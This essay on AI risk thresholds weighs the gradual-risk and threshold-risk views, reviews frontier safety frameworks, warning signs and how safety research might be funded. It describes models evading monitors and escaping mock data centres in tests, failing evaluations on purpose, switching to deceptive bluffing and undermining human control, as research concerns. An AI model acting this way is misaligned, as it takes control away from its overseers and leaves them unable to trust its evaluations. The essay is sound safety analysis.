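AI companies and regulators already use several kinds of threshold. Koessler and colleagues distinguish between thresholds for the computing power used in training, for what a model can do, and for the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using it only to pick out models that need closer study.

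A limit on harm is the most direct kind of limit, but estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which AI abilities would push risk above that level, and base most decisions on tests for those abilities.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts about these choices in autumn 2024. Participants generally agreed that there should be several kinds of threshold, that outsiders should be able to check them, and that companies should disclose when a model exceeds one. They disagreed about how to set the levels and how many to have. Some doubted that thresholds are a suitable tool, although the survey did not ask about this directly.

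In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) planned to detect when models develop a baseline ability in instrumental reasoning, or working out what steps would help achieve a goal. The April 2026 framework instead has one level for stealth and situational awareness, with no separate levels for instrumental reasoning. A model reaches this level when it is good enough at learning about its own situation and evading basic oversight that the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards.

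That wording suits the threshold view, because the company must act on what a model might be able to do, even if the model has behaved well. But the new level is also part of a graded system, in which Google DeepMind uses "tracked" levels like this one for risks of significant but not severe harm, and higher "critical" levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the company's reliance on its own judgement.

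Google DeepMind and Anthropic also differ on whether a threshold should require evidence that something has already happened. A model reaches Google DeepMind's lower critical level for AI research once people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though AI was automating some parts of it.

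Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress applies if the company observes or expects the acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, basing that judgment on what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A threshold that a forecast can meet gives people more time to prepare, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements.

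After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, safety experts argued that the models involved had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's policy, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help. OpenAI's policy is to halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the model qualified.

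The attack was strong evidence of dangerous ability, since OpenAI said its models had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw. But it did not show that they could do the same to "many" well-protected critical systems. It also involved hundreds of cooperating agents, whereas the definition refers to what a single model can do with tools. OpenAI could have settled much of the question by testing the model on, say, 50 well-protected systems and publishing how many it broke into.

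Even then, someone would have to decide whether 5 out of 50 is enough to count as "many", or if it takes 20. The company making this decision would also bear the cost of a halt. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues worried about this conflict of interest and warned that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

A policy may need a threshold even when risk grows smoothly, so the use of thresholds in policy does not show that risk itself has a step. Many countries forbid people to drive with more than 0.05% or 0.08% alcohol in their blood. The risk of a crash rises smoothly through both levels, but police need a definite limit to enforce. AI companies similarly need to decide in advance when to add safeguards, whether risk grows smoothly or begins at a threshold.

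The shape of the risk curve affects how much harm a badly placed limit can do. On the logistic curve described earlier, suppose a company means to stop one unit below the midpoint but stops only half a unit below it. If the steepness a is 1, the risk rises from 27% to 38%. If a is 10, it rises from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 150, roughly 150 times as high. A policy therefore needs a larger safety margin the closer the curve is to a step.

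### Signs that might come first

Under the threshold view, the most useful early sign may be an agent's chance of success if it tried to resist. Developers can estimate this by instructing a model to evade a monitor or escape from a mock data centre. If three successive generations succeed 2%, 10% and 35% of the time, developers can extrapolate the trend, even if no model ever tries this without instructions.

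Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) relied partly on evidence of this kind. It argued that the company's models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but acknowledged low confidence that the tests had revealed their full abilities. A model that recognised such a test might also fail it on purpose, so the measure is least reliable for the most dangerous models.

Tests of separate abilities can give warning before a model combines them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for instance, assesses strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication separately. Suppose an attack needs three independent abilities. If a model succeeds at each 30% of the time, separate tests already show substantial ability, but the whole attack succeeds only 3% of the time. At 60% each, the attack succeeds 22% of the time, and at 90% each, it succeeds 73% of the time.

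If a task requires three abilities and one lags far behind, developers should watch that one most closely. A model that succeeds at two of them 90% of the time and at the third 2% of the time has less than a 2% chance of completing the task. If the third then jumps to 90%, the overall chance jumps to about 73%, and developers could not have predicted the timing from progress on the other two.

Ajeya Cotra expects situational awareness, one of these abilities, to develop gradually, with no sharp line between unaware and aware systems. In the recorded talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra compares it with arithmetic. Smaller models knew the answers to particular sums that were common in their training data, and larger ones began to use something more like a general method. Cotra expects models to gain the skills that make up situational awareness in a similar way.

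Jacob Steinhardt suggests looking for strategies that do not yet score better than a model's current one but soon will. His *Emergent deception and emergent optimization* describes behaviour as a competition between simple and complex strategies, in which a complex strategy can replace a simple one once a model is capable enough to use it well. Suppose an honest answer earns a model an average score of 0.7, while a bluff earns 1 if the human judge believes it and 0 if not. Bluffing scores higher on average once judges believe more than 70% of bluffs. A developer who finds that judges believe 40% of bluffs from one generation of models, 50% from the next and 60% from the one after has reason to expect a switch to bluffing soon, even if the models still answer honestly.

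This approach is promising because developers can measure the cause of a change without waiting for the change itself. But they have to think of the harmful strategy in advance, and a capable model may find one they did not consider.

Researchers can also provoke failures. Adam Jermyn argues in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens* that people would be in much more danger if the first sharp left turn came in systems near human level, because researchers would have had no chance to study one in a weaker system. Jermyn proposes putting weak models in settings that encourage them to become misaligned. One reader replied that people could also study human-level systems safely inside a simulation, though others doubt that such systems would stay contained. Experiments on weak models would at least show whether a proposed warning sign appears before a known failure.

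Developers can forecast rare failures by studying the prompts most likely to cause them. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10-million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce a harmful answer one time in ten. Reading a single answer to each of the 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have revealed no harmful answers. But the forecast assumes that real prompts resemble the tested ones, so it could miss a failure that occurs only when an agent could actually escape control.

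Signals from training have a mixed record as early warnings. In the cases described earlier, probing for ways to cheat increased before the July attack, but biased reasoning did not increase in Anthropic's models. Invented facts came before malicious answers only with some kinds of training data.

False alarms limit what developers can do with such signals. Suppose one training run in 50 produces a dangerous model, and a signal appears in 90% of dangerous runs and 20% of harmless ones. Only about 8% of the runs with the signal are dangerous. That would justify inspecting every such run more closely, but few companies would abandon one on that evidence alone.

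A sudden improvement in behaviour can be a warning too. If models become steadily more likely to deceive as they grow, and the largest one then appears completely honest, its training may have worked or it may have detected the test. Developers could compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test.

These signs help only if people notice them and act. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. Better measurements would not have been enough in July, because an OpenAI team had seen early signs weeks before the attack. A company can reduce that problem by deciding beforehand who receives each warning, who has the authority to stop a run, and how long they have to respond.

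## Dividing safety research between the two views

Companies and funders have to choose which safety research to support before anyone knows which view is right. Some research is useful mainly if risk grows gradually, some mainly if it begins at a threshold, and some in both cases.

| Work | If risk grows gradually | If risk begins at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing observed failures | Also prevents larger failures of the same kind | Fixes may stop working at the threshold |
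| Measuring trends in failures | Helps forecast later harm | May show little until too late |
| Theory of the goals of strong reasoners | Experiments may teach the same lessons sooner | May be the only way to prepare |
| Methods that must work first time | Less urgent, since people can correct mistakes | Essential |
| Halting development | Gives up benefits to avoid risks people might have managed | Prevents a catastrophe for as long as the halt lasts |
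| Understanding models' internal workings | Helps find the causes of failures | May reveal a dangerous goal before a model acts on it |
| Experiments that tell the views apart | Show where other effort should go | Show where other effort should go |
| Extra time | Allows more rounds of testing and repair | Allows more theory before the threshold |

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is an example of the first kind of work. Anthropic had its model Claude develop ways to fix known alignment failures, with encouraging results. But the company notes that some failures are too rare or too recent to have tests. It also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A failure that first appears at a threshold would be new, so this method could not fix it in advance.

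### A simple model of the choice

Suppose a funder gives a share x of its budget to research that helps only if the continuous view is right, and the rest to research that helps only if the threshold view is right. Let q be the probability that the continuous view is right. If returns diminish so that four times the money achieves twice as much, the expected result is

q√x + (1 − q)√(1 − x)

At the best split, moving a little money in either direction gains nothing, so q/√x = (1 − q)/√(1 − x). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

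x = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

A funder who considers the two views equally likely should therefore split the money equally. At q = 0.7, the continuous view's share is 84%, and at q = 0.9 it is 99%. These shares are more lopsided than the probabilities because returns diminish fairly slowly in this model. If returns were logarithmic, the shares would equal the probabilities, and if returns did not diminish at all, the more likely view should get all the money.

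Higher stakes under one view can change which view gets more of the money. Suppose q is 0.7, but a failure under the threshold view would be three times as bad because nobody could correct it. The threshold view then has a weight of 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, against 0.7 for the continuous view. The continuous view's share falls from 84% to 38%. But if research on the threshold also achieves only a third as much for the same money, the two effects cancel out and the share returns to 84%. So a funder could consider a threshold the greater danger and still spend most of the money on ordinary failures, because little can be done about the threshold in advance.

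Work that helps under both views can deserve a large share even if it is less effective than specialised work. Suppose that under either view it achieves 60% as much as research specialised for that view, and that its results add to those of the other research. If q is the probability that the continuous view is correct, the best shares for continuous-view research, threshold-view research and shared work are in proportion to q², (1 − q)² and 0.6². At q = 0.5, the shared work gets 42% and each specialised kind gets 29%. At q = 0.7, the shared work gets 38%, research for the continuous view 52% and research for the threshold view 10%.

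Evidence is valuable if it arrives before the funder spends the money. At q = 0.5, the best split gives an expected result of 0.71, but a funder who knew which view was right could get 1. An experiment that gave the right answer 80% of the time would raise the expected result to 0.82, and it would be worth spending up to about 26% of the budget on it.

This calculation assumes that the answer comes in time, which Soares doubts. Developers can start repairing a failure the day they discover it, but work on a theory that takes 20 years to develop has to begin long before anyone can confirm that the theory is needed.

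### Soares's survey of research plans

Soares reviewed the main research plans in 2022 and concluded that most of the field was not working on the sharp left turn. For each plan, he asked whether its success would keep an AI aligned once the AI's capabilities began to generalise widely.

One plan was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds. Truth is harder to specify than diamond, so this plan depends on already having solved the problem it is meant to solve.

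Another plan is to train a second network to report what the first one knows, including any thoughts of deception. Soares compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. Scientists might learn to decode vision in early mammals and keep their tools working as far as the primates, then find them nearly useless when one species invents language and abstract mathematics. If the second network became capable enough to keep up with the first, people would have to make sure it was honest too.

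He was more positive about interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings. He thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on an AI's difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design allowed people to aim it at a goal of their choice, and the tools gave them enough understanding to do so. He doubted all three, but he still wanted more of this research because better tools would help other plans.

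Soares based these judgements on imagined conversations, most of which he did not check with the people concerned, and he warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. He forecast "death by problem not assailed" because he thought too few people were trying to solve the problem, though he wanted others to keep looking for ways to avoid it.

Soares said he would become more hopeful if 200 people were pursuing 100 fairly independent plans aimed at the hard part, even if he expected each plan to fail. If each plan had a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 87% with 100 plans and 18% with ten. So he too favours spreading effort, but among different approaches to the threshold.

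The allocation model supports part of Soares's complaint. The first money spent on a neglected area achieves the most, so research on a threshold should get some funding if it has any chance of being needed. But someone who is 90% confident in the continuous view would give it only about 1% of the budget, or 10% if a failure at the threshold would be three times as bad. His complaint is therefore much stronger for people who already think a threshold is fairly likely.

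### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) describes three kinds of scenario without assigning probabilities. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are largely enough to align advanced AI. In intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible but a large research effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, the problem is essentially unsolvable, so nobody should build very advanced AI.

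Anthropic called its plan a "portfolio approach". It would improve its training techniques, which might be enough if the problem was fairly easy, and study models' internal workings in case it was harder. If the problem turned out to be unsolvable, the company would gather evidence of this and warn others. It aimed most of its research at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected the work to make the most difference. The allocation model leads to the same choice, since spending has little effect where success is assured or impossible.

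These scenarios differ in how difficult alignment is, not in how suddenly risk appears. But Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, which is what the threshold view predicts. Anthropic concluded that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

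Since then, ordinary alignment work has gone better than many people feared. One reader told Hubinger that Anthropic should keep doing it but everyone else should work on something else. Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for current models, but he expected the problem to get harder. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, said that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

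Anthropic's staff can prepare for a sharp left turn without believing that one will happen. In *Concrete reasons for hope about AI*, an Anthropic employee gives the personal view that such a turn is not "anywhere near certain". The employee had seen helpfulness and harmlessness generalise at least as well as capabilities, but still considered alignment failures of this kind likely enough and serious enough to monitor for.

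The incidents of 2026 then shifted more effort towards failures that had already been observed. Anthropic announced changes to its containment, monitoring and models on 31 August, and assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Better security can help under both views.

Critics doubt that Anthropic has taken its pessimistic scenarios seriously enough. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the charge that the company promised to act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario, while its leaders publicly expressed strong optimism that AI could be controlled. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause development, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down.

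In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise matches the 2023 plan, but it protects people only if the evidence arrives in time, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario may be sudden and hard to spot.

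### A halt or many smaller measures

The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the global halt that Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book. He thought governments were extremely unlikely to agree to one, and that a badly designed halt could do harm, for instance by stopping the leading companies while others caught up.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MacAskill was staking humanity's future on a single plan, which depended on AI progress staying gradual enough for people to keep it safe. MacAskill answered that the book came closer to relying on a single plan. He preferred to try everything that might help, including technical research and ways to slow an intelligence explosion. He put the risk of takeover between 1% and 40%, which he considered high, but not so high that only a halt could make a difference.

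Another reader asked how such small measures could delay advanced AI by decades or make it safe. If they could do neither, the reader thought people should propose a plan that would work, even if it was hard to achieve.

The best way to divide the research depends on how much each measure reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 10% and each of ten measures removes a tenth of what remains, it falls to 3.5%. If it starts at 95% and each measure removes only a hundredth of what remains, it is still 86% after all ten. In the second case, even a halt with a 15% chance of success would do more good, if success removed the whole risk.

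The parts of a portfolio can also interfere with each other. MacAskill recalled talking to someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea, and nothing came of the conversation. Campaigning for a halt may therefore reduce funding for safety research, an effect the allocation model leaves out.

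The two sides disagree more about the odds of catastrophe than about the next step. Bensinger argued that governments should start monitoring AI chips now so that they can slow or stop development later if needed. MacAskill said he supported having more options of this kind. Another critic of the proposed halt agreed that being able to slow down later would be extremely valuable. Someone who expects gradual progress can support such monitoring as insurance.

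### Slowing down as a hedge

Slowing development could help under both views, but only if people use the extra time well. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that slowdowns should be predictable and verifiable, and that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

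Competition puts any company that slows down alone at a disadvantage, a problem that Axios compared to the prisoner's dilemma. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gave the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By its own estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely. Every company can reason this way, so all of them may keep racing even if they would all prefer to slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

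In November, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

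The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, much less than the length of the delay itself. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so training that starts in January can use better methods than were available in November.

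The delay could still serve its stated purpose, since six more weeks of security work would make the model harder to steal even if the delay barely postpones dangerous capabilities. But it gains almost no time for alignment research in general. If dangerous capabilities were otherwise two years away and research progress followed the square-root rule, two or three extra days would increase total progress by about 0.2%.

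Waiting before using a new model for AI research would gain more time. Anthropic will try this for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, and Amodei suggested that a law could require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

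Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would work with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Under the square-root rule, adding four months to two years would raise what safety research achieves by about 8%. The delay would be useful, but well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped slowing down might provide. Both estimates depend on one model of AI progress, so their agreement adds little confidence.

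Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown this long would probably require an international agreement. He therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful engineering solves most problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence.

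If risk begins at a threshold, slowing down slightly may not help. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h but now thinks 85 km/h is more accurate, and he believes the driver needs to stop.

How much slowing down helps depends on how far ahead the driver can see. With a one-second reaction time and good brakes, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 28 metres from 50 km/h and 13 metres from 30 km/h. If the edge becomes visible 20 metres ahead, a driver who has slowed to 30 km/h can stop in time, but one still doing 50 km/h can't. Similarly, slower AI development protects against a threshold only if some warning comes first and leaves developers enough time to stop.

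Slowing down now could also have drawbacks. MacAskill leaned slightly towards thinking faster progress now was good, though he often changed his mind. If AI systems started improving themselves earlier, they would have less computing power, so they might improve more slowly. Society would also recognise the danger sooner. A delay might therefore gain time now but leave less time during the most dangerous period.

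### Two objections to hedging

Dividing the money may leave every project too small to succeed. The square-root model assumes that the first few dollars achieve the most, but some projects achieve nothing below a minimum size. If three projects each need 40% of the budget to achieve anything, an equal split wastes all of it, whereas a funder could pay for two in full. Soares thought that the theoretical research he favoured would take a century at its recent pace, but that 50 people might succeed where three to six had not.

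This objection applies more to individual organisations than to the whole field. One laboratory can specialise in repairing observed failures while another works on theory. But somebody still has to check the overall balance, because each organisation may choose the work that is easiest to fund or publish.

The other objection is that nobody can assign a meaningful value to q, and that the relative stakes and the returns to research are just as uncertain. If q could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, and a failure at a threshold could be one to three times as bad as a failure under the continuous view, the best share for the continuous view ranges from 5% to 84%. A funder cannot use a formula with such uncertain inputs to decide how to divide a budget.

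But a funder can choose a split without knowing q. Under the square-root rule, an equal split achieves 71% of the maximum whichever view is right, while putting everything on one view achieves either 100% or nothing. An equal split therefore gives the best guaranteed result, at least if the stakes and returns are similar under both views.

Any split also implies a value of q. If stakes and returns are equal, a company that spends 95% of its safety budget on research for the continuous view is acting as if that view were 81% likely. If its staff think the probability is 50%, they should either move some of the money or explain why they think research on a threshold achieves less than a quarter as much as research for the continuous view.
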